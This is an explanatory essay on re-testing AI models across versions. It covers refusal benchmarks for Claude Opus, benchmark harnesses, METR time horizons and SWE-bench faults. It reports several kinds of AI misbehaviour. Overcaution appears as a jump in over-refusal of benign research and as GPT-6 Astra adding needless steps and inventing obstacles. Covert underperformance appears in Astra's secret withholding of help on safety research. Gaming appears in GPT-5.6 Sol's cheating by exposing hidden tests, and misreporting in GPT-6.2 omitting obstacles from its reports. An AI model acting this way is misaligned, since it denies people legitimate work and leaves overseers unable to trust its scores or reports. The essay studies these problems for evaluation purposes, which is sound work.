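A model that refuses the dual-use prompt but answers the benign one is presumably reacting to the protein. The prompts aren't perfectly matched, though, because in the sample group printed in the paper they also differ in the design software and binding strength they specify.

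Nineteen models took the test, among them three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. These are their refusal rates:

| Prompts | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are indistinguishable. They differ in six of 703 pairs of runs, three in each direction, and they don't differ on any prompt when the majority of its five runs decides the result. This comparison largely serves as a null test, because random variation and judging errors would also have produced differences. Both must therefore be small on these prompts.

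Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 112 runs changed from answered to refused and one changed the other way. Going by the majority of each prompt's five runs, Opus 4.7 refuses 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 answered and answers none that Opus 4.6 refused. Counting prompts is safer than counting runs, because runs of the same prompt are not independent evidence. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split of 23 to 0 would occur about once in four million times. The 23 prompts account for 115 runs, close to the 112 that changed, so most of these prompts probably went from being answered nearly every time to being refused nearly every time.

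The paper's results section classifies 21 of the 23 newly refused prompts as benign and two as borderline, but its discussion section describes all 23 as benign. Eight of the 23 are requests for a protein that binds to a human target, a routine step in drug research. The two borderline prompts are requests for computer scripts.

### Tightening or better targeting

Opus 4.7 refuses more, but a higher refusal rate doesn't show whether a model has become better at recognising dangerous requests. *Youden's J*, a measure from diagnostic medicine, is more informative. A doctor uses it to judge a test by the share of sick people it detects minus the share of healthy people it wrongly flags. In RefusalBench, the dual-use prompts take the place of the sick and the benign prompts that of the healthy:

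$$J = (\text{share of dual-use prompts refused}) - (\text{share of benign prompts refused})$$

$J$ is 1 for a model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign one, and 0 for a model that refuses both kinds equally often, such as one that refuses everything or nothing.

Suppose a model refuses 60 per cent of dual-use prompts and 10 per cent of benign ones, so that $J$ is 0.5. Its successor could differ in several ways:

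| Successor | Dual-use refused | Benign refused | Average | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter with everything | 80% | 30% | 55% | 0.5 |
| Better targeted | 80% | 10% | 45% | 0.7 |
| More over-refusal | 60% | 30% | 45% | 0.3 |

The better-targeted model and the one with more over-refusal have the same average refusal rate, and only $J$ separates them.

For Opus 4.5 the calculation is 1.000 − 0.329 = 0.671. Opus 4.6 scores 0.667 and Opus 4.7 scores 0.234, a fall of 65 per cent that comes entirely from more refusals of benign prompts. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression in calibration with no gain in safety. Results for other models also show that a higher refusal rate does not necessarily mean a higher $J$. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, refuses 94.6 per cent of all prompts, the most in the test, but its $J$ is only 0.04. xAI's Grok 4.20 refuses fewer than half and has the highest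 $J$, 0.79.

Opus 4.7's extra refusals of legitimate work are well established, but RefusalBench rules out a benefit only for requests that the older versions already refused. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused every dual-use prompt, so $J$ could not have gone up unless benign refusals had gone down. A separate set of 15 plainly harmful requests left no room for improvement either, because every Opus version refused all of them in every run. If Opus 4.7 had become better at spotting dangerous requests in disguise, RefusalBench would not have detected the improvement.

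$J$ also depends on which requests a model ought to refuse. The dual-use prompts describe research that might be legitimate, so a perfect score requires a model to turn away some honest scientists. Weidener and colleagues say that experts would have to review the borderline prompts in particular before anyone could call a refusal right or wrong, and $J$ leaves those prompts out. If the 15 plainly harmful requests replace the dual-use prompts in the formula, the score for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rises from 0.13 to 0.92. The Opus scores don't change, because those models refuse everything in both sets.

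### A change in the model or in front of it

Weidener and colleagues compared Anthropic's four models with the other providers' and found that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's, after adjusting for task type and risk level. They attribute this to the access path, meaning the model together with whatever filters Anthropic puts around it, and don't claim that Opus 4.7's weights are responsible. One of their reasons is that 99.8 per cent of Anthropic's refusals have the same reason code, "safety policy", which suggests a few standard templates more than case-by-case judgement.

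That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. When a filter blocks a response, the scoring rules can assign the code "safety policy" without any review by the judges. Among the 15 harmful requests, all of Anthropic's refusals were filter blocks, as were the great majority in a follow-up experiment on system prompts. If the refusals in the main test were also filter blocks, the uniform "safety policy" code largely reflects the scoring rule. In that case, the blocks themselves are better evidence, since they come from a filter by definition.

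The follow-up experiment tested five models on 36 of the prompts under four system-prompt conditions, ranging from no system prompt to an instruction to refuse when in doubt. Amazon's Nova Pro had a refusal rate of zero under three conditions and 86.7 per cent under the strict instruction. Opus 4.7's rate stayed between 94 and 100 per cent under all four. A filter unaffected by the system prompt would produce this stability, but so would a model that already refuses almost everything, since its refusal rate could barely rise.

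Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate had more room to change on the benign prompts, and it rose from 41.7 per cent with no system prompt to 61.7 per cent when the system prompt vouched for the user as a qualified researcher. Something in the access path must therefore respond to the system prompt, either directly or through the answers it leads to. The main results contain a further hint of a shared filter, since Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.3 per cent of all the benign prompts, almost exactly the same as Opus 4.5 and 4.6, although it is a different model.

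All three versions in the comparison ran in May 2026, behind whatever filters Anthropic used for each of them that month. The 32.9 per cent for Opus 4.5 may therefore differ from what a biologist would have seen on the day of its release. That makes no difference to someone choosing a model in May, but the jump from 4.6 to 4.7 may come from a change in filters, in weights or in both.

All five authors work at a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and write that they have seen some providers refuse research tasks that others fulfil. Their paper compares models as controllers of automated research pipelines, where one refusal can stop the whole pipeline, so they probably have a practical interest in fewer refusals. Their code and most of their data are public, so others can check the counts. That interest is more likely to have affected how they interpreted the results, for instance when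 they treated a loss of benign answers with no visible gain as a plain regression.

### The wider audits of 2026

Other comparisons from the same year covered more developers and had mixed results. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) tested models that accept pictures as well as text. They gave 726 prompts designed to elicit harmful content to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus, and later gave the same prompts to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni. Human annotators rated every response for harm and marked outright refusals.

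The newer GPT and Claude models refused much less often than their predecessors and produced harmful content more often. Claude produced it for about 19 or 20 per cent of prompts, up from under 3 per cent. RefusalBench found the opposite trend for Opus, though the prompts, models and dates all differ.

The size of the change is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports harm rates of 4 to 7 per cent for GPT-4o and 26 to 27 per cent for GPT-5, a rise of about 20 points on both text and picture prompts. But its summary of changes lists an 8-point rise for the GPT models overall and a 4-point fall on text prompts. The summary also lists a 5-point fall for Qwen, whose reported rates hardly change.

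The group of annotators also changed, from 17 people in the first phase to 12 in the second. The statistical model allows for each annotator's severity, but unless some people took part in both phases, it can't separate the effect of a harsher group from that of more harmful responses. A harsher group alone wouldn't explain why Pixtral's rates fell while those of GPT and Claude rose. Pixtral Large is also a bigger model than Pixtral 12B, so the difference between them could be due to size as well as age.

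*The Moving Target* (2026) compares three generations of each of four open chat model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma), without human judges or hosted services. It runs each model on adapted versions of five trustworthiness tests, with three wordings of each test, for a total of 180 evaluations and 36,000 scored answers. From one generation to the next, the average score moved by 6.4 to 9.4 percentage points, depending on the method of analysis.

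This average ignores direction, so a rise of 8 points and a fall of 8 points count the same. It would also be above zero if nothing had changed, because random differences can't cancel out when their signs are ignored. *The Moving Target* therefore estimates how much movement chance would produce and finds several times as much, but it calls the result descriptive and doesn't claim statistical significance. It recommends labeling every such score with a date and an exact model version and, in its conference abstract, advises against applying the score to a later version without a new measurement.

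*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* seems to point the other way. The researchers ran 21 open models on their own hardware, collected over seven million prompt-and-response pairs, and found that refusal rates were more stable within a family of models than between families. From Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B, the share of harmless prompts refused in one of the tests rose from 6.6 to 8.6 per cent. The Qwen models refused little in every generation. The researchers conclude that a single measurement is "reasonably representative" of a family for the generations they studied, but say their data can't show whether this will hold for future ones. With so few generations per family, the differences between families were not statistically significant ($P$ = 0.07 for refusals of harmless prompts).

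### How far the studies conflict

The studies disagree partly because they compare changes against different baselines. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, refusals of harmless prompts range from 0.3 to 40.7 per cent across models on another of the tests, so a 2-point rise within the Llama family looks like stability. For someone who uses only Llama, however, refusals went up by almost a third. *The Moving Target* compares each generation with the one before, and by that standard a change of this size would be drift.

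The audit of 21 models also compares averages, which can hide changes in individual prompts. In the 2023 study, GPT-4's score on the US medical licensing exam fell by only about 4 points between March and June, but 12.2 per cent of its answers changed. Even when an average is representative of a model family, a chemist may not be able to use it to predict whether the next version will answer her question.

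The studies also differ in what the researchers could test. Those who run open models on their own computers test the weights and whatever settings they choose. Ford and colleagues, and Weidener and colleagues, sent their prompts to hosted services, where a filter can change the results between versions without any retraining. If a filter caused the jump at Opus 4.7, the jump doesn't contradict the finding that open models keep their habits from one generation to the next, because no study of weights alone could have detected such a jump.

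The choice of prompts also affects how much change a comparison finds. Weidener and colleagues wrote their prompts to test the limits of what a model will do, so a small shift in those limits can change the responses to many of them at once. The harmless prompts in the audit of open models are mostly about social groups and other everyday sensitive subjects, such as religion, so a developer can tighten its rules on proteins without affecting the answers to those prompts.

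Whether an old score is good enough for a new version remains disputed. The Opus results are the strongest evidence here, and they favour measuring again. A tester who compared Opus 4.5 with 4.6 would have found no difference on any of the 141 prompts and could reasonably have expected the same of Opus 4.7, but the score on the benign prompts changed by 43 points. Past stability is a reasonable basis for a first guess about the next version, but it can't replace a test, and the audit that found this stability includes no claim that it can.

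Even a careful retest can miss a change in a model if it uses the wrong settings. Kaplan gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, extra training on medical advice, a varying share of which was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved like a version trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90 per cent. With the same weights but reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the share rose. Kaplan induced this change deliberately and in a small model, so it may not resemble an ordinary update. But the experiment shows that two versions can behave alike under one reasoning setting and differently under another, and using identical prompts doesn't guarantee identical settings.

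### When the old version is gone

Narayanan and Kapoor could check the prime-number result because OpenAI still offered the March version in July. They noted that the company kept such versions for only a few months at the time. Once a provider retires a hosted model, its stored answers are the only baseline left. Audits of open models should remain repeatable for longer, because open weights last as long as somebody keeps the files.

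Part of a hosted baseline can disappear before the model is retired. Opus 4.5 still ran in May 2026, but if Anthropic had changed its filters since the release, testers could no longer run the model with its original filters.

Testers can return to stored answers when new questions come up. They can relabel the answers with a new judge, strip out backticks or check whether refusals have become shorter. Weidener and colleagues keep the text of every response to their main prompts, along with the prompt's identifier and run number, so that others can repeat the judging. For the 15 harmful requests, they withhold the requests and responses and publish only the labels and a digital fingerprint of each request. Outsiders who obtain a copy of those requests can therefore verify it, but they can't reassess the answers. Ford and colleagues kept all the responses from their first phase for annotation.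 If they still have them, they could ask the second group of annotators to rate a sample and measure how much harsher or milder that group is than the first.

Relabelling cannot produce an answer to a prompt that the tester didn't send, or a second run of a prompt that she sent only once. If OpenAI had withdrawn the March version of GPT-4 before July 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor could still have seen that all 500 numbers were prime, but they could not have tested that version on composite numbers.

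## Repeating capability tests as models and tests change

The 2023 dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers resulted from the testers' choice of numbers. Newer capability tests, or *benchmarks*, use longer tasks, such as repairing a fault in a large program or working out the rules of an unfamiliar game, so more things can affect the score. Two scores are comparable only if the testers used the same tasks, scoring rule, computing budget and *harness*, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions.

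### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based computer games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve every game. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, gives the model two scores on the same set of games, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

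A game can run to hundreds of moves spread over many separate requests, so something has to carry information from one request to the next. The Standard harness leaves this to the model, which writes notes and chooses which ones to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model works through before it answers:

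| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

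Reasoning effort is part of the computing budget, and it changes scores by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but hardly affects them in the adapter. The effort setting also doesn't reliably indicate how much a run consumes. In the Standard harness, the run at maximum effort cost about half as much as the run with no reasoning, presumably because a model that plans badly wastes moves. Testers who want to repeat such a test should therefore record the tokens or dollars spent as well as the setting.

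According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the press widely compared Astra's score of 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from the adapter. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, a rise of 55 points over Sol rather than the 92 in the press comparison.

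TNW's headline goes too far the other way, though. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described turning on retained reasoning and condensed conversations for Sol. If those settings also tripled Sol's 7.8 per cent, it would score about 23 per cent, so a better harness can't explain most of Astra's result.

ARC Prize now reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from all developers under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with its developer's own tools. Either setup works for repeated testing if both the old and new model versions run in it. The adapter is riskier over long periods because the developer may improve those tools between tests, and the higher score would look like an improvement in the model.

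### What counts as a success

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures ability at software tasks by *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and got three very different estimates because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same harness (METR, 2026).

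By cheating, METR means raising the score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden methods. In one task, Sol packed code into its interim submissions that exposed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depends on what the testers do with these attempts:

| Cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
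| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

Each rule for scoring cheating has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do tasks it might have solved honestly, and counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that a horizon of 11.3 hours puts Sol about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Under the most generous rule, Sol's horizon would be more than 20 times as long.

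Even if every version is scored by the usual rule, a new version that is more capable but cheats more can score lower than its predecessor. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often a model cheats, so a small edit to the instructions could shift the horizon.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the text before publication, although METR states that this changed none of its conclusions.

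### When only the analysis changes

A time horizon can also change with no new test runs. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

$$p=\sigma\big(\beta(\log h-\log t)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $p$ the probability that the model completes it, $h$ the time horizon and $\beta$ the steepness of the curve. When $t=h$, the term in brackets is zero, so $p$ is one half.

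In March 2026, METR (2026) explained a mistake in this calculation. Until 3 March its software had penalised steep curves, which made all the curves slightly too flat. The strongest models succeed at most of the tasks, none of which takes a human more than 30 hours, so their curves fall to one half near the end of the available data, and a flatter curve reaches one half later. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. It affected earlier models less and tended to raise the horizons of the weakest ones. A chart combining old uncorrected values with new corrected ones would have shown a false slowdown in progress. METR had kept its results, so it could recalculate the whole series.

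The calculation has other odd effects near the end of the data. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's occasional failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's horizon *fell* from 12 hours to 9, because the best-fitting curve was much steeper without those failures. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35 per cent. These changes mostly stay within the published margins of error, which often span a factor of two in each direction. A 20 per cent difference between two versions' horizons is therefore weak evidence that one version is better. In January, METR (2026) had already warned that many people overstate the precision of its measurements.

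### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs from 12 open-source programs. The model gets a description of the bug and the program's code, writes a fix, and passes if the fixed program passes tests that the model can't see. OpenAI selected and checked the bugs in 2024, and most developers came to quote their models' scores at every release. OpenAI withdrew its support for the test in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

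OpenAI had noticed that the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and it asked whether the models or the test were to blame. It chose 138 problems that its older model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them:

- In 35.5 per cent, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct repairs. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned.
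- In 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the description left out. One described a single fault, but its tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1 per cent had various other faults.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to problems a model had trouble with, so it overstates how common such faults are in the whole set. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the 500. If those were impossible, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent, and the slow rise to 80.9 per cent would mean models were running out of solvable problems.

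Some models solved problems they should have failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. Those problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score rose over those six months. In one case, a test required a parameter that the problem description didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and the later release of the program that introduced it, which suggests that the model's training data included the release notes.

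*Contamination* means that a model has seen the test problems or their answers in training. To look for it, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns. A judge model rated how much each response revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given away the answer in the strongest cases. GPT-5.2 reproduced a repair from a snippet of the problem's description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a problem's description and repair when given only its identification number. OpenAI shows convincingly that all three models had seen some of the problems, but doesn't show how many points this added to their scores.

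Contamination is especially a problem for repeated tests because it tends to move scores in the direction people expect. A newer version usually trains on more recent text, in which discussions of the test have had longer to accumulate. Its score can then rise on the same tasks in the same harness without any gain in programming ability.

Keeping test tasks private makes it less likely that models have trained on them, and METR keeps about 85 per cent of its tasks private. When it excluded the public ones, Opus 4.6's time horizon dropped from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of tasks about optimising AI software, and METR suspects that a few tasks have too much influence on the estimate. Contamination could also explain the drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, METR's simple checks found no sign that the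 model had memorised them, and Opus 4.6 also does well at this kind of work elsewhere. Keeping tasks private also prevents outsiders from checking them for the sort of faults that OpenAI found in a public test.

A replacement test can have problems too. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February, but by July it estimated that about 30 per cent of the test's tasks were broken. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks itself, now labels the old test "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch uses only 484 of that test's 500 problems, and it significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026. Unless it reran the older models, its scores from before and after that month also come from different harnesses.

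### Saturation, and how to link one test to the next

Even a test without leaks or faults becomes less useful once models solve nearly all of it, which testers call *saturation*. At Astra's launch, OpenAI reported that the model had saturated three benchmarks, scoring 98 per cent on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 100 per cent on a test of hacking ability and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. These tests could still reveal a loss of ability in Astra's successor, but hardly any gain.

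Testers then switch to harder tasks, and the new scores don't continue the old series. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore lists results from its first set of tasks separately from results from the larger set that replaced it, even though the method is the same.

Models that took both an old test and a new one can connect the two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give every model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and every benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ on a common scale, and assume that

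$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

with the same S-shaped function $\sigma$ as in METR's curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test scores 50 per cent. The slope $\alpha_b$ is large if the tasks in a test are all about equally hard, because models then go quickly from failing most of them to solving most of them.

Suppose that three successive models have taken two tests, and only the second model has taken both. For simplicity, set $\alpha_b=1$ for both tests and let the old test have difficulty 0:

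| | Old test | New test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | – | 0 |
| Model 2 | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Model 3 | – | 73% | 4 |

Since $\sigma(0)=0.50$ and $\sigma(2)=0.88$, the first two models' scores on the old test place their capabilities at 0 and 2. Model 2 scores 27 per cent on the new test, which is $\sigma(-1)$, so the new test's difficulty is 3, one unit above Model 2's capability. Model 3 scores 73 per cent on the new test, which is $\sigma(1)$, so its capability is 4, one unit above the test's difficulty.

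The second step was therefore as large as the first. On the old test, Model 3 would have scored $\sigma(4)$, or 98 per cent. Anyone who had kept using that test would have seen scores rise by 38 points and then by only 10, and might have concluded that progress was slowing.

The comparison between the two tests in the example depends entirely on Model 2. If Model 2 had taken the new test with a better harness and scored 50 per cent, the new test would appear to have a difficulty of 2 and Model 3 a capability of 3, which would halve Model 3's lead. The example also assumed the slope of the new test, because determining it takes at least two shared models, and preferably many more.

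Ho and colleagues fit all the values together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They exclude any model with three or fewer scores. On their scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year.

A single number per model hides some changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its estimated capability predicted, and several Claude models did worse on a test that involves images. A new version that improved at programming and got worse at vision could keep the same $C_m$, just as a refusal rate can stay level while the model starts refusing some prompts and stops refusing others. Leaked answers and faulty tasks also affect the estimates, and many of the scores come from outside testers who used different harnesses for different models. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates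 the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks, where almost every model still scores near zero.

They also tested the method as an alarm for sudden progress. In simulations where models began to improve twice as fast, it usually detected the change within two or three months. But it also gave a false alarm in 38 per cent of simulations with no acceleration, so they suggest using it only to decide what to investigate further. Linking works best for continuing a long series. Giving two particular versions the same tasks provides much stronger evidence of how they compare.

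### Low scores that are not inability

All of this assumes that a model tries equally hard on every task. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers began to suspect that GPT-6 Astra did not. On safety research, it added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. A project to evaluate sabotage by AI models made no progress for days until the researchers switched to another model.

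OpenAI published its investigation on 4 November. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes the main findings, and a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, describes the experiments in more detail. The researchers built pairs of programming tasks that differed only in the names in the code, the comments and the documentation, so that one task in each pair looked like research on AI safety and the other like research on making AI more capable. They used a checklist that the model couldn't see to measure how much of the work it completed.

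Astra completed about 10 per cent of the checklist items on the safety tasks and 16 per cent on the others. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed practically no gap. Open refusals explain little of the difference, as OpenAI found when it removed one group of runs after another:

| Runs included | Gap |
|---|---|
| All | 6 points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without runs whose written reasoning showed an intention to withhold help secretly | 4.7 points |
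| Also without runs whose reasoning contained any ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

The last row suggests that ethical doubts are linked to the missing work, even in runs where Astra never wrote that it would do less. It doesn't prove that the doubts cause the missing work, because excluding runs based on what the model wrote may also change the mix of tasks.

Astra also did this in daily work. Its reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25 per cent of employees' requests about safety and 0.11 per cent of their requests about capabilities. These requests are not matched pairs, so they are weaker evidence than the experiment, but they show that the behaviour occurs outside a test. In one of the eight examples that the Russian business publication Инк mentions, Astra left a source, which described violence, out of a safety evaluation.

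OpenAI considered two possible causes but didn't settle on either. According to IT之家, the gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. In certain tests, one of the automatic graders in that stage had scored models higher for secretly giving less help than for openly refusing or fully complying. A dataset from another stage of training also made models more likely to invent missing permissions or stop work on safety grounds. When OpenAI subtracted the weight changes this dataset had produced, the gap disappeared and Astra completed more of the safety tasks. But other experiments did not show that the dataset could cause the problem alone, and subtracting weights is not part of normal training.

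OpenAI's simplest hypothesis is that Astra was too cautious. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. The researchers found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to hide its abilities or obstruct safety work, though they can't rule out motives that never appeared in its written reasoning. thezvi is much more alarmed, and regards silent, selective sabotage of safety research as perhaps the most fundamental form of misalignment. He quotes an OpenAI employee who thinks the model is just uncomfortable with work such as training other models to break safety rules. He also quotes the researcher Neel Nanda, who replies that a well-behaved model would openly say it was uncomfortable.

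For someone interpreting a score, it matters more that Astra left work undone than why. A tester with only the safety tasks would have measured 10 per cent and could easily have mistaken that for the limit of Astra's ability. Removing open refusals, the usual correction, would have left most of the error. Only a second set of tasks, equally difficult but with a different apparent purpose, showed that Astra could do more.

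The same method can help explain a drop in scores between two versions. If the new version does worse on the safety tasks but equally well on their counterparts, the cause is unlikely to be lost programming ability. If it does worse on both, it may have lost ability or be holding back on all the tasks, and comparing the pairs won't show which. The system prompt also has to stay the same, since one added line about being careful changed the result so much.

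In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that with the next release, scores fell slightly on OpenAI's biology tests for the High threshold, the lower of two danger levels, and rose slightly overall on those for the Critical threshold. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. He worries that the model may have held back on purpose. The small fall could equally be chance or a real loss of knowledge, and the scores alone give no reason to prefer any of these explanations.

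## Scheduled monitoring of live services

Testers usually run capability tests when a developer releases a new version, while monitoring also covers the time between releases. In 2025, Dai and colleagues built a monitoring system called AI Watchman. Every two weeks it asks models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat thousands of encyclopedia articles, and it publishes the refusal rates on a website. In its first summer, the charts showed two sudden rises in refusals that OpenAI had not announced, one on articles about Israel and one on articles about abortion. The evidence for both rises is weaker than it appears in the charts, mainly because the system ran each prompt only once per round.

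### How AI Watchman works

1. Dai and colleagues took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 that other researchers had found to be heavily censored on the Chinese web. They sorted the 421 topics into 52 categories.
2. For each topic they chose up to ten Wikipedia articles, 3,121 different ones in all. They fixed every article at one revision, so later edits can't alter the prompts, and had the articles machine-translated into Chinese for DeepSeek.
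3. The prompt is "repeat after me:" followed by the article.
4. A server sends the prompts through the companies' APIs. A round takes about ten days, and each response carries the date on which its batch finished. OpenAI's *moderation endpoint*, a filter that developers can call separately, receives the bare articles once a week.
5. Besides checking the lists of refusal phrases, software searches the responses for error codes, such as DeepSeek's "Content Exists Risk".

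Wikipedia's neutral tone makes it more likely that a model refuses to recite an article because of its subject, not its style. But few people ask a chatbot to recite an article, and a model that won't recite one on abortion may still answer questions about abortion.

The website also has a chart that approximates ChatGPT's refusals. It counts an article as refused if either the moderation endpoint flags it or the GPT model declines it. The approximation leaves out the app's system prompt, its router and anything it has stored about the user.

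| System | Refused overall | Refused on sensitive topics in China | Articles with mixed results between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% | 173 |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 62 |
| Moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 5.2% | 92 |
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% | 31.4% | 7 |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% | 3 |

The last column matters most for monitoring. A full round has 3,774 entries, presumably because some articles belong to several topics. GPT-4.1 refused 183 entries in the 26 August round and 194 in the 1 September round. Almost as many articles got mixed results, with GPT-4.1 refusing them in some rounds and repeating them in others. DeepSeek refused about 95 entries in each full English round, and only seven articles got mixed results. Many of its refusals arrive as error codes, so a filter that always treats the same text the same way would explain this consistency.

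The moderation endpoint was steady in summer 2025, flagging either 89 or 90 articles in each of the nine full rounds. It gave mixed results on 92 articles overall, but most of these probably come from an older version of the filter, which flagged only 12. Changed results for four articles in one topic would therefore be unusual for DeepSeek or the endpoint, but much less so for GPT-4.1.

### The drop from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5

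OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 would refuse less often than its predecessors, and Dai and colleagues see the drop from 3.9 to 1.2 per cent as confirmation. But 69.8 per cent of GPT-4.1's refusals gave the length of the text as a reason, against 5.2 per cent of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, the two rates are

$$3.9\% \times (1-0.698) \approx 1.2\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.2\% \times (1-0.052) \approx 1.1\%$$

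so nearly the whole drop consists of GPT-5 objecting less to long texts. The calculation is rough. The figure of 3.9 per cent matches none of the dated GPT-4.1 rounds in the paper's appendix, which range from 3.6 to 5.1 per cent. Even at 5.1 per cent, though, the rate without length refusals would be under 1.6.

Discarding every refusal that mentions length would be a mistake, because length may not be the real reason. GPT-4.1 declined to repeat the article "Persecution of Uyghurs in China" on the grounds that it was very long and sensitive, but it had repeated longer articles more than 380 times.

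On 15 August 2025, the testers also began making second attempts with a shortened article after these refusals. The chart that imitates ChatGPT switched from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 in the same month, so some of the fall on that chart may come from the second attempts rather than the new model.

The new rule makes the measured refusal rate depend on the reason the model gives for refusing. Suppose a model refuses an article 60 per cent of the time, whether or not the text is cut. If it always cites length, a refusal is counted only when the model refuses twice in a row, so the measured rate is 36 per cent. If an update leads it to cite sensitive content instead, it gets no second attempt, and the measured rate rises to 60 per cent even though the model is no more likely to refuse than before.

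Silent non-compliance can also lower the refusal count. In February 2025, DeepSeek refused to repeat Wikipedia's text about Taiwan in Chinese, English, Spanish and French, though not in Russian. In April it wrote its own text instead, which called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". AI Watchman's rules don't count that as a refusal.

### Two sudden rises

Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20 to 60 per cent. GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no such rise. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have been responding to outside pressure over the war in Gaza, perhaps by trying out a policy on one model first.

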